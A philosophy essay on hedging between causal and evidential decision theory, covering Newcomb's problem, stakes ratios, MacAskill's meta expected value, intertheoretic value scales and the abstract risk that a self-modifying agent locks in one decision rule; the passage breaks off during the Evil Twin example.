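# Stakes sensitivity in combining causal and evidential decision theory, and the risk of lock-in

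## What are causal and evidential decision theory, and how can an agent be unsure between them?

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are rival accounts of how a rational agent should choose. Under CDT, an agent should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome, while under EDT, it should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. The difference rarely shows in ordinary life, because acts are usually evidence of the results they cause. Setting an alarm, for example, both causes one to wake on time and is evidence that one will. The theories give different recommendations only when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

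Philosophers have argued about such cases for more than fifty years, and a person who has read both sides may well be unsure which theory is right. One proposal is that she should decide by working out the value of each act under each theory, weighting those values by how likely she thinks each theory is to be correct, and choosing the act with the highest total. Oddly, a theory she thinks is probably false can then determine what she does, if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. This might be worse for an agent who can rewrite how she makes decisions, since she could end up following the improbable theory permanently.

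### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought to his colleagues' attention in a 1969 essay, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor with an excellent record guessed what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Her choice now cannot change what is in the box.

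| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing is based on the outcomes on the diagonal of the table. People who take one box almost always get a million dollars, while people who take both almost always get $1,000. So if she takes one box, she should expect to get the million.

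The argument for two-boxing is that she should take both boxes because, although she does not know whether the million is there, taking both leaves her $1,000 better off either way. If the million is there, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing.

Each argument sounds conclusive until one hears the other.

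### The two expected values

Both theories calculate an act's expected value by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if one performs the act. They differ only in how they interpret that "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study, where the value of studying depends on the probability that she passes *if* she studies.

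EDT reads it as a conditional probability: how confident should the agent be in the outcome, on the supposition that she in fact performs the act? CDT reads it as the probability of a counterfactual: how confident should she be that the outcome would come about if she were to perform the act? MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, gives simple versions of the two formulas. Write Cr for the agent's credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1), V for how much she values something, and O for a way the world might be. The evidential expected value (EEV) and causal expected value (CEV) of an act A are then

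EEV(A) = the sum, over every O, of Cr(O | A) × V(O and A)

CEV(A) = the sum, over every O, of Cr(A ⇒ O) × V(O and A)

where the upright bar means "given that" and the arrow means "if I were to do A, then O would be the case".

Take a perfect predictor. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is certainly there; given that she takes both, it certainly is not. So

EEV(one box) = 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000

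EEV(both boxes) = 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

and EDT favours one-boxing by $999,000.

For the causal calculation, let q be her credence that the million is already in the box. Since her choice cannot move the money, q is the same whichever act she considers:

CEV(one box) = q × $1,000,000

CEV(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 whatever the value of q, so its advice is the same whether the agent expects to find the million or an empty box.

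The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential values become $990,000 and $11,000, so the gap shrinks a little but EDT's recommendation stays the same. EDT makes that recommendation whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the two theories in a way that may be easier for readers used to statistics. EDT maximizes an average over the agents who actually perform the act, which reflects every correlation between act and outcome. CDT maximizes an average over what would happen if an outside intervention made everyone perform the act, which reflects only the act's effect. Sjölander's running example is the Smoking Lesion, in which a genetic lesion makes people more inclined to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Smoking itself is usually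 assumed to be pleasant and harmless. Smokers still get cancer more often because they are more likely to have the lesion, which a statistician would call confounding.

### Why an informed person might believe a little of both

The Smoking Lesion counts against EDT. Smoking is evidence that one has the genetic lesion, so EDT seems to advise against it, but giving up this harmless pleasure would not remove the lesion. Most people who think about the case agree with CDT.

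Other cases favour EDT over CDT. In the Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills every psychopath. She would like a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live in a world with them than die, and she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press. If she is confident that she is not one, CDT tells her to press, which strikes most people as reckless. EDT tells her not to. Another objection to CDT, known as "Why Ain'cha Rich?", is that one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers do not, which is awkward for a rule meant to help people get what they want. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor had rigged the game in favour of one-boxers before anyone chose, and that by the time of choosing both boxes were worth more than one. This is a good reply, but it has not ended the argument. MacAskill describes a literature in which every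 major view faces strong counterexamples and some participants doubt that any rule can avoid them all.

Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem. In the latest large survey, from 2020, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or said they did not know the subject well enough. Among the other 1,071, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 31% gave some other answer (the figures overlap slightly because respondents could endorse more than one option). Decision theorists lean much further towards two boxes, which is CDT's verdict. A breakdown by field in a commentary, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, shows 73% of them favouring two boxes and 21% one box, but the group had only 48 members, so a few changed answers would noticeably shift these percentages.

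The 21% figure is not a credence in EDT, because several newer theories also recommend taking one box. One is functional decision theory, on which an agent should take account of other decision-makers whose choices match her own. A head count is also weak evidence in philosophy, since whole professions have been wrong before. But the survey does support some doubt about CDT. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that when a number of intelligent and well-informed specialists defend EDT, nobody should be nearly certain that CDT is correct. An agent who defers to the experts would give CDT the larger share of her credence and EDT some of the rest, and the reasoning that follows requires no more than that.

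### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the rule

An agent can be unsure whether EDT or CDT is the correct rule for turning her beliefs and wants into a choice. This differs from most doubt, which concerns facts, such as whether it will rain or whether the opaque box is full. In Newcomb's problem, she could know exactly how reliable the predictor is, how he decided whether to fill the opaque box, and how much money each box might hold, and still not know whether to take one box or two.

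MacAskill calls the first kind empirical uncertainty and the second normative uncertainty. His opening example comes from ethics. A person can spend £20 on a good dinner or on four bednets that would protect eight children from malaria. She may know everything relevant about the dinner and the nets and still not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

The familiar way to handle empirical uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected value. In another of his examples, a doctor's patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. Drug A completely cures the first but is fatal in the second, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either. If a complete cure is worth 100, a near-cure 99 and death 0, the expected values are 50 for A, 99 for B and 50 for C. The doctor should give B, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

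MacAskill's proposal is to handle uncertainty about the rule in the same way, with theories in the place of diagnoses. Let p be the agent's credence in EDT. If she divides all her credence between EDT and CDT, the meta expected value (MEV) of an act is

MEV(A) = p × EEV(A) + (1 − p) × CEV(A)

and she should choose the act for which this is highest. With more than two theories in play, each one adds a term of its own, weighted by her credence in it. The two-theory version is enough to show how the method behaves.

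Suppose she has a credence of only 0.1 in EDT and thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is in the box. With a perfect predictor, the numbers are as follows.

| | EEV | CEV (q = 0.5) | MEV (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $501,000 | $451,000 |

She thinks CDT is nine times as likely as EDT to be correct, yet the sum is $99,000 higher for taking one box, because EDT's stakes are much larger. A theory's stakes in a decision are the difference in value, according to that theory, between the act it recommends and the act its rival recommends. Here EDT's stakes are $999,000 and CDT's are $1,000. Weighted by her credences of 0.1 in EDT and 0.9 in CDT, they come to $99,900 and $900. Her even odds about the million don't affect the result, because q adds the same amount to the causal value of both acts.

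An agent hedges when it lets the theory it finds less credible decide because enough is at stake according to that theory. The credence at which the verdict flips depends on how the stakes under the two theories compare. The calculation also relies on two assumptions that philosophers dispute: that a dollar of evidential value and a dollar of causal value measure the same thing, so they can be added, and that an agent ought to hedge at all.

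### From Nozick to the Evidentialist's Wager

The idea of giving weight to both theories comes from Nozick, who returned to Newcomb's problem in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) after noticing that people's judgements about the boxes shift when the sums in them change. This should not happen if everyone simply follows one theory, because changing the amounts does not change what either theory recommends, so long as the predictor is reliable and EDT and CDT still disagree. Nozick held that nobody can be fully confident in either solution, a point highlighted in *Evolution in Action*, Reason's review of the book. He suggested that an agent assign a weight to each theory and choose the act with the greatest combined value.

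Nozick thought that both principles were legitimate, and his weights measured how much force each one should have rather than an agent's credence in it. His view therefore amounts to a new decision theory that blends the old two. MacAskill, who says that he and the philosopher Toby Ord reached the basic idea before finding it in Nozick, thinks this is a mistake. If the weights measure legitimate force, we need an explanation of what sets them and why the two kinds of value should be added together. If they are credences, the agent's confidence in each theory sets them, and the values are added because that is how one takes an expectation. This objection seems right, but it leaves open whether an agent should take expectations over decision theories in the first place.

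MacAskill developed the argument in his 2014 Oxford thesis and then in a 2016 journal article, *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, which uses hedging to explain why intuitions favour CDT in the Smoking Lesion and EDT in the Psychopath Button. If the intuitions that seemed to support EDT come partly from hedging, they are weaker evidence that EDT is true, so the article counts in favour of CDT. In 2021, MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Caspar Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Johannes Treutlein used the same approach in the Evidentialist's Wager to argue that an altruistic agent should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she has much more confidence in CDT. The two results are compatible because the 2016 article concerns which theory to believe, while the Wager concerns which theory to act on when one is still unsure.

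### When the agent can change the rule

The agent keeps the same decision procedure when she hedges, so she remains open to correction. She calculates MEV today and takes one box, and tomorrow she will calculate it again with whatever credences she then has. If a new argument lowers her credence in EDT from 0.1 to one in ten thousand, EDT's discounted stakes in the standard problem fall to about $100, CDT's rise to nearly $1,000, and she goes back to taking both boxes.

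An agent self-modifies when it rewrites its own decision rule or builds a successor with a different one. People can do this only clumsily, through habits, vows or instructions to others, but an agent whose rule was editable code could do it directly. A rewrite need not be final, since the new rule might allow further changes. Lock-in is a self-modification after which the agent follows one decision theory whatever it later learns about which is correct. An agent that had locked in EDT would take one box in today's problem, as the hedging agent does, but would keep taking one box even if EDT were later decisively refuted.

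Rewriting oneself is also an act, so it has an evidential and a causal expected value. An agent who maximizes MEV would decide whether to do it by the same weighted sum that led her to one-box on a credence of 0.1. Could a theory she thinks improbable then become her permanent rule simply because more is at stake according to it?

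## How do the stakes decide between the two theories?

In the earlier example, a credence of 0.1 in EDT was more than enough for the agent to take one box. How small could it have been? If she switches from the act CDT recommends to the act EDT recommends, she gains EDT's stakes if EDT is correct and gives up CDT's stakes if CDT is correct. Once she weights each amount by her credence, EDT's act has the higher MEV when

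p × (EDT's stakes) > (1 − p) × (CDT's stakes)

Let r be the stakes ratio, which is EDT's stakes divided by CDT's. Dividing both sides by CDT's stakes gives p × r > 1 − p, and so

p > 1/(1 + r)

The right-hand side is the threshold credence in EDT, above which an agent follows EDT and below which she follows CDT. In the standard Newcomb problem r is 999, so the threshold is one in a thousand. Someone who is 99.8% sure of CDT should still take one box if she maximizes MEV and values every dollar equally.

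Newcomb problems have a convenient version of the formula. Suppose the opaque box holds either M or nothing, the transparent box holds K, and the predictor is right with probability a whichever way the agent chooses. EDT's stakes are then (2a − 1) × M − K and CDT's are K, which makes the threshold

K / ((2a − 1) × M)

The threshold stays low even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With the usual payoffs, it is 0.1% for a perfect predictor, 0.2% for one who is right 75% of the time, and 5% for one who is right 51% of the time.

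The way the agent values money matters more. Most people would get less use out of their thousandth $1,000 than out of their first. MacAskill says that he would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1 million, so the million is worth about 100 times as much to him as the thousand. On that scale EDT's stakes are 99 and CDT's are 1, and the threshold is about 1%. (If anything it is lower, because an extra $1,000 would mean less to him if he already had the million.)

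Anyone with MacAskill's attitude to money and even a 2% credence in EDT ought to take one box, so a fairer test of which theory people find plausible would make the stakes equal. In his balanced case, the opaque box holds $20 or nothing and the transparent box holds $10. Taking one box therefore pays $20 or $0, and taking both pays $30 or $10. Each theory's stakes are $10, so the threshold is 50% and an agent who maximizes MEV follows the theory she thinks more likely. MacAskill, who once called himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", feels almost no inclination to take one box here. He starts to feel it only when the opaque box might hold about twenty times as much as the transparent one. If he was maximizing MEV, his credence in EDT would be about 5%, though he says only that it should be small.

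| Case, with a perfect predictor | EDT's stakes | CDT's stakes | r | Threshold credence in EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem, every dollar valued equally | $999,000 | $1,000 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Standard problem, as MacAskill values money | 99 units | 1 unit | about 99 | about 1% |
| Opaque box worth 20 times the transparent one | 19 units | 1 unit | 19 | 5% |
| Balanced case | $10 | $10 | 1 | 50% |

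All of this takes for granted that both theories measure value on the same scale.

### A million lives and a stick of gum

MacAskill took two examples from Nozick and made them more extreme. In High-Stakes Predictor I, the transparent box contains a stick of gum. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, that box contains a wish that would save a million terminally ill children. If he expected her to take both boxes, it contains nothing. According to EDT, she is choosing between a million lives and some gum, while according to CDT, the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and she is only choosing whether to have the gum as well.

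High-Stakes Predictor II reverses this. The transparent box contains a wish that would save a million children. The opaque box contains an identical wish and a stick of gum if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Since the predictor is perfect, the choice under EDT is between a million lives plus some gum (one box) and a million lives (both boxes), so only the gum is at stake. Under CDT, leaving the transparent box means failing to save a million children, whatever the opaque box contains.

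| | EDT's stakes | CDT's stakes | Act with the higher MEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Stakes Predictor I | A million lives, less a stick of gum | A stick of gum | Take one box |
| High-Stakes Predictor II | A stick of gum | A million lives | Take both boxes |

In both High-Stakes Predictor I and High-Stakes Predictor II, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. MacAskill thinks it would clearly be a mistake to take both boxes in the first case or only one in the second. An agent who maximizes MEV would agree with him on almost any credences in the two theories. Even if a child's life were worth only a million sticks of gum, which is surely too few, she would take one box in the first case as long as her credence in EDT was above one in a trillion. In the second, she would take one box only if her credence in EDT was within one in a trillion of certainty.

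### An act that neither theory recommends

The threshold formula compares the act EDT recommends with the act CDT recommends. When there are more than two acts to choose from, some third act may have the highest MEV.

MacAskill's example, which he credits to Toby Ord, is the Four-Box Predictor, in which the agent faces both high-stakes cases at once. Boxes A and B are the opaque and transparent boxes from the first case, and C and D are those from the second. She always takes A and C, and decides whether to add B (the gum), D (the visible wish) or both. If she takes B, A is empty, and if she takes D, C is empty, because the predictor will have foreseen her choice.

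The table's causal values leave out whatever is already in A and C, because it counts equally towards every option. The last column gives each act's MEV for an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each theory.

| Boxes taken | EEV | CEV, beyond what A and C hold | MEV at p = 0.5, on the same basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 million lives + 1 gum | Nothing | 1 million lives + ½ gum |
| A, B and C | 1 million lives + 2 gum | 1 gum | ½ million lives + 1½ gum |
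| A, C and D | 2 million lives | 1 million lives | 1½ million lives |
| A, B, C and D | 1 million lives + 1 gum | 1 million lives + 1 gum | 1 million lives + 1 gum |

EDT recommends taking only A and C, and CDT recommends taking everything. Taking A, C and D has the highest MEV. Each theory ranks this act second, worse than the best by a single stick of gum. If either EDT or CDT is correct, she can be sure that the correct theory doesn't recommend this act, yet it still seems the sensible thing to do. The doctor who prescribed drug B was in the same position.

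If she had compared only the two recommended acts, taking A and C or taking everything, she would have given up a large chance of saving a million more children for the sake of some gum. Each theory's stakes between those acts are about a million lives, so r is almost exactly 1 and she would have just followed the theory she thought likelier. An agent who maximizes MEV can in this case act on EDT's advice about one pair of boxes and on CDT's advice about the other, because she does not first pick a theory and then obey it.

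### Do people's judgements follow the stakes?

If MacAskill is right that hedging explains people's intuitions about the famous examples, the examples that seem to favour EDT should have the highest stakes ratios.

To estimate the ratios, he asks how large a *causal* risk a person would accept for the same benefit. In the Smoking Lesion, he imagines that the smoker would still smoke if doing so caused a 1% chance of moving her into the group at high risk of lung cancer, and would hesitate only at around 10%. That makes r about 10, well below his 99 for the standard Newcomb problem. For the Psychopath Button, he imagines that the only way to kill all psychopaths is to fire a gun at one's own head with one chamber in a hundred loaded. He would not do it, so r is above 99. He needs the ratios to fall in this order because people tend to side with CDT about smoking, disagree about Newcomb's problem,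 and side with EDT about the button. A 5% credence in EDT, the figure his turning point implied, would give his own verdict in all three cases, since the threshold is about 9% for smoking, 1% for the boxes and below 1% for the button.

MacAskill also changes the stakes within a single example. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke before they are 35 and then burst into flames on their 35th birthday, dying after hours of agony. A woman who will be 35 tomorrow has a mild, passing desire for a cigarette. Smoking would not cause the fire, so CDT still recommends it, but he finds it very clear that she shouldn't smoke. Some causal decision theorists told him that she should, but he doubts that this is their real intuition.

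This explanation is neat, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one philosopher's reactions, and he made the estimates himself while knowing what his theory required. In "The Evidentialist's Wager", MacAskill and colleagues mention a study they ran with others, in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. They describe it in one sentence, without the sample size, payoffs or percentages. The result is some reason to believe that judgements move in the expected direction, but it doesn't show how far they move or whether hedging is the cause.

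### Doubts about the story

People may respond to the stakes because they do not quite believe the story. A person who is told that a predictor is never wrong may suspect that her choice somehow affects what is in the box. If she does, even CDT can recommend taking only one box.

Suppose that she is certain of CDT but has a credence c that her choice settles what the box contains. If it does, taking one box gains her M − K. If it does not, taking one box costs her K. CDT therefore recommends one box when c × (M − K) is greater than (1 − c) × K, which simplifies to

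c > K/M

This is the same threshold as before for a perfect predictor, except that a doubt about the world replaces the credence in EDT. A convinced causal decision theorist with a 5% suspicion of this kind would switch at the same payoffs as an agent who believes the story and has a 5% credence in EDT, so we can't tell them apart by observing that they switch when the stakes change.

A convinced evidentialist can also reach both of MacAskill's verdicts if she slightly doubts the predictor's accuracy. Suppose he is right 99% of the time in High-Stakes Predictor II. Ignoring the gum, taking one box then has an evidential value of 990,000 lives, while taking both has a value of 1,010,000, because the visible wish is certain and there is a 1% chance of a second one. EDT therefore recommends both boxes, as CDT does, and there is no disagreement to hedge against. The two theories disagree in this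 case only if the predictor is virtually perfect, which is hard to believe even for the sake of argument.

MacAskill replies to this kind of objection that his verdicts would stay the same if the stick of gum became the lives of ten thousand children. A causal decision theorist would then need to be more than 1% confident that her choice affects the box to take one box in the first case, and an evidentialist would need to think the predictor wrong about 0.5% of the time to take both boxes in the second. These doubts are larger than the ones needed before, but still small for an infallible predictor.

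He also replies that he doesn't need such extreme cases, because the order of the stakes in the three familiar examples is enough. This does not help much either, because CDT alone would give the same pattern if people had a similar suspicion of hidden causation in each example. The suspicion would matter more where EDT's stakes are relatively larger.

The philosopher Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that one-boxing comes from an illusion of influence. He pointed out that EDT's advice loses its appeal in medical examples like the Smoking Lesion, although the pattern of cause and correlation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. MacAskill could answer that the stakes ratio is lower in the medical examples. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* recounts Ninan's argument and reports two experiments that bear on it. These are harder for MacAskill to explain, because the payoffs never changed.

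Participants imagined a game show that offered them $1,000. A machine had already predicted whether they would accept, and had put $1 million in their bank account if it expected them to refuse. Refusing is equivalent to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (85%) refused the $1,000. In the second, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine used information it had collected before the show, and asked participants what they would receive in all four outcomes, including the two in which the machine was wrong. In that experiment, 31 of 92 (34%) refused.

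The two groups came from different recruitment websites, and the researchers excluded about 70% of participants in each experiment, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the comparison is rough. The researchers suspect that the extra questions caused most of the difference. In a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, a computer program also predicted people's choices from data it already had, and 65% of the 40 participants still took one box. The researchers think people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, but stop when they have to think about what happens if the machine is wrong.

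The stakes ratio was the same in both experiments, so the stakes cannot explain the change. The second group also seems unlikely to have been hedging. If the two-thirds who accepted the $1,000 believed the story and were maximizing MEV, their credence in EDT must have been at most about 0.1%, or about 1% if they valued money as MacAskill does. Few people are that confident about a question they have just encountered.

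People may still hedge a little. An experiment could test this by varying the payoffs and asking participants how likely they think it is that their choice affects the money. For now, ordinary intuitions are weak evidence that anyone weighs EDT against CDT by how much is at stake under each. Whether a rational agent *ought* to do so is a separate question.

### Weights that are not credences

Someone might also respond to the stakes because both principles are partly right, as Nozick held. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Nozick asks whether a prudent person would not hedge her bets, and then says he wants to claim more than this.

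If Nozick's weights equal an agent's credences, his rule and the MEV rule recommend the same act in every case above, so no experiment on what people choose could distinguish them. The rules would diverge if she learned something that lowered her credence in EDT, because that alone would not be a reason to change Nozick's weights.

The two views also differ on the Four-Box Predictor. For MacAskill, there is one sense of "ought" in which the agent ought to do whatever the correct theory recommends (take A and C, or take everything), and another, relative to her uncertainty, in which she ought to take A, C and D. On Nozick's view, the weighted sum is itself the correct theory, so there is no sense in which she ought to do anything other than take A, C and D. MacAskill thinks this misdescribes her situation, which is uncomfortable partly because she knows that the correct theory recommends some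 other act.

He also objects that it is not obvious why there should be two kinds of value here. A person who values both knowledge and wellbeing values two different things, whereas evidential and causal expected value are two ways of allowing for uncertainty about the *same* things, such as lives or dollars. This objection seems fair, although a pluralist could reply that Newcomb's problem gives us reason to think there are two kinds of value, because the arguments for each choice are so compelling.

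A pluralist doesn't have to use weights. Bales, in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018), argues that it is indeterminate what rationality permits, and that EDT and CDT are each one way of making the notion precise. Similarly, one could draw the line for "tall" at six feet or an inch higher without misusing the word. On this view, in the standard Newcomb problem, taking one box is permissible if the notion is made precise with EDT, taking both is permissible if it is made precise with CDT, and nothing further settles the matter.

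On its own, this idea leaves no role for the size of the payoffs. Whether one may take both boxes would be just as indeterminate in High-Stakes Predictor I, where a million lives are weighed against a stick of gum. And if EDT and CDT are the only two ways of making the notion precise, taking A, C and D in the Four-Box Predictor would be impermissible on both, although it is the only act there that looks safe.

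## Can the stakes of two decision theories be measured on one scale?

The threshold of one in a thousand in the standard Newcomb problem holds only if a dollar counts for as much under EDT as under CDT. Without that assumption, saying that more is at stake according to EDT is like saying that a room at 68 degrees is warmer than a room at 20 without knowing the units. The rooms are equally warm if the first temperature is in Fahrenheit and the second in Celsius.

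### Why moral theories often lack a common unit

Philosophers know this difficulty mainly from ethics, where they call it the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Suppose pushing one man off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing five people. A consequentialist theory recommends pushing him and a deontological theory forbids it. Someone who is evenly split between the two and wants to hedge has to know whether killing the man is worse on the deontological theory than losing four extra lives is on the consequentialist one, and neither theory contains the answer.

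*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) sets out, but goes on to reject, a general argument that differences in value can't be compared across theories. A theory can compare its own differences in value. Suppose it ranks A above B and B above C. If it ranks a guarantee of B equally with a 50/50 chance of A or C, then the difference between A and B is as large as the difference between B and C. But multiplying all of the theory's values by ten leaves every such ranking the same, so the rankings don't determine how large one unit is. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that some theories only put options in order, which leaves no numbers to multiply by probabilities.

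The problem arises even between similar theories. Utilitarians count every year of good life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to people who have had less. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Extending a life from 16 years to 25 is then worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian (5 − 4). Extending a life from 64 years to 73 is again worth 9 to the utilitarian, but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian. If we assume they value the younger person's extra years equally, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If we instead assume they value the older person's extra years equally, it equals about 17.

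Tarsney (2017) gives a similar example about mass in *Rationality and Moral Risk*. An Aristotelian measures a small metal coin at 1 obol and a modern physicist measures it at 0.72 grams, so we infer that an obol is 0.72 grams. Had they measured a balloon full of air instead, the Aristotelian might have found 1 obol and the physicist 2 grams, which would give a different rate. We trust the rate from the coin because we assume that they agree about how heavy coins are. So even when two theories both use numbers, we need something they agree on before we can convert one scale into the other.

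### One value function and two kinds of probability

EDT and CDT have an obvious candidate, which is the value of outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues propose in the Wager that the value function V in the formula for EEV should be the same as the one in the formula for CEV:

V_EDT = V_CDT

Their reason is that a decision theory specifies how an agent should act on the values and beliefs she already has, not what she should value.

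If the theories share a value function, an act's EEV and CEV can differ only when the probability of some outcome *given* the act differs from the probability that the outcome *would* come about if the agent performed the act. When an agent is offered $1,000 and no predictor is involved, both theories value accepting at $1,000 more than refusing. Ordinary choices like this one can serve the same purpose as the coin.

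An example in *Moral Uncertainty* shows why it is natural to match theories where they agree. Two utilitarians value human welfare equally, but one gives no weight to animals and the other values an animal's life at half a human's. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 to the first and 500 to the second. We could rescale the second view so that this world is worth 100 on both, but then a human life would be worth only a fifth as much on the second view as on the first. Anyone who started to care about animals would have to care less about people, which is absurd.

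EDT resembles the second view in that it counts outcomes CDT ignores, namely those that an act indicates without causing. Shrinking EDT's scale to compensate would make a life worth less if EDT were correct. This is a reason to distrust scales that aim to give every theory equal influence, such as those that equalize the variance of each theory's values. Rules that avoid comparing theories altogether also have a drawback. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that they can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expected value according to every theory the agent has any credence in.

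### Where the shared values come from

MacAskill and colleagues defend the shared value function in two ways. The simpler defence applies to an agent who takes her values from an axiology, a theory of how good different outcomes are, and wants only the outcome it ranks best. Suppose the boxes hold doses of a medicine. She has no doubts about how good it is to save a life, and is unsure only whether to go by what her act would cause or by what it is evidence of. Both value functions come from her axiology, so they are identical.

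If she is also unsure which axiology is correct, she could value each outcome at its average across the axiologies she finds credible, and use that average in both formulas. If the two formulas used different values, at least one of them would misrepresent how she values outcomes.

The other defence is for an agent with no such outside source of values. It uses a representation theorem to derive her values from her preferences. If her preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a value function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected value. But preferences that meet the conditions for EDT will fail to meet those for CDT, so we cannot derive both value functions from her actual preferences.

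MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by using a theorem, published by the philosopher James Joyce in 1999, that covers both theories. Joyce starts from preferences and beliefs that each include a supposition. For instance, an agent might prefer going for a walk, supposing that it is sunny, to reading indoors, supposing that it rains. She might also think that rain, supposing that it is cloudy, is more likely than a breeze, supposing that it is sunny. If these attitudes meet Joyce's requirements, they determine a single probability function, and a value function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Further conditions make the suppositions either evidential, which gives EDT, or causal, which gives CDT.

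An agent's attitudes under one supposition are enough to construct her value function, so EDT and CDT only need to agree about her attitudes under that supposition. MacAskill and colleagues choose a tautology, such as "either it is raining or it is not". Supposing something that must be true changes none of her beliefs, whether she supposes it evidentially or causally, so both theories place the same requirements on her attitudes under that supposition, and one value function serves for both. MacAskill and colleagues note an exception when she gives some event zero probability but thinks that it might happen if something else were the case.

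The theorem shows that evidentialists and causalists need not disagree about how much better one outcome is than another. But it fixes the value function only up to a choice of zero point and unit, so V_CDT = V_EDT and V_CDT = 10 × V_EDT both fit everything the agent prefers and believes. The first is the natural choice, since she has only one set of attitudes to outcomes and we would need a reason to measure it in two different units. Joyce also concedes that the evidential theory has the right account of value, and regards causal expected utility as that same value on the supposition that one performs the act. This is good support for a shared scale, but it comes from an interpretation of the theorem rather than from its proof.

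### How wrong could the scale be?

Suppose that the right relation is instead

V_CDT = k × V_EDT + m

where k is a positive number. The constant m adds the same amount to the CEV of every act, so it has no effect on CDT's stakes. The factor k multiplies them. If r is still the stakes ratio on the shared scale, maximizing MEV now favours EDT's act when p × r > (1 − p) × k, and so

p > k/(k + r)

When k is 1, this equals the earlier threshold. The table shows how the threshold changes as k grows. Its last column gives the value of k at which an agent with 10% credence in EDT is indifferent between the two acts.

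| Case | r | Threshold, k = 1 | Threshold, k = 10 | Threshold, k = 100 | k at which the threshold is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem, every dollar valued equally | 999 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 111 |
| Standard problem, as MacAskill values money | 99 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 11 |
| Opaque box worth 20 times the transparent one | 19 | 5% | 34% | 84% | 2.1 |
| Balanced case | 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 0.11 |

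In the standard problem, she would take both boxes only if a dollar mattered more than 111 times as much under CDT as under EDT. In High-Stakes Predictor I, where the choice is between a million lives and a stick of gum, k would have to be over a hundred billion, even if a child's life were worth only a million sticks of gum. A rough idea of the scale is enough for cases like these, but when the opaque box is worth only twenty times the transparent one, her choice would change at a k slightly above 2.

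### Does the shared scale favour EDT?

MacAskill and colleagues expect altruistic agents who use the shared scale to follow EDT in most cases, because the universe probably contains many other agents whose choices correlate with theirs. They raise the objection that setting k to 1 therefore "stacks the deck" for EDT, and compare it with a dispute about population ethics.

Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, and average utilitarians want the highest average. To compare the two views, we might assume that they value happiness equally in a world with one person, where the sum and the average are the same. In a world of *n* people, giving everyone one more unit of happiness is then *n* times as valuable on the total view. Brian Hedden, quoted in MacAskill and colleagues' *Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but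 halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the total rises by 6 billion and the average falls by a half, so the stakes are 12 billion times larger on the total view. An agent who maximizes expected value across the two views should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view.

Hedden thinks this is crazy, and many people reject the one-person comparison because of it. If they are right, perhaps we should also reject V_EDT = V_CDT, which matches EDT and CDT when acts are evidence only of what they cause.

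MacAskill and colleagues reply that the cases differ because the average view never has the higher stakes on the one-person comparison, whereas CDT sometimes does on their own scale. In their example, Evil Twin, an agent can give $10,000 to an effective charity from box A, and box B holds another $20,000 for the charity if a 99% reliable predictor expected her to take only box B. Her evil twin, whose choice is perfectly correlated with hers, faces the same choice with half the amounts and will give his money to an anti-charity that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar.

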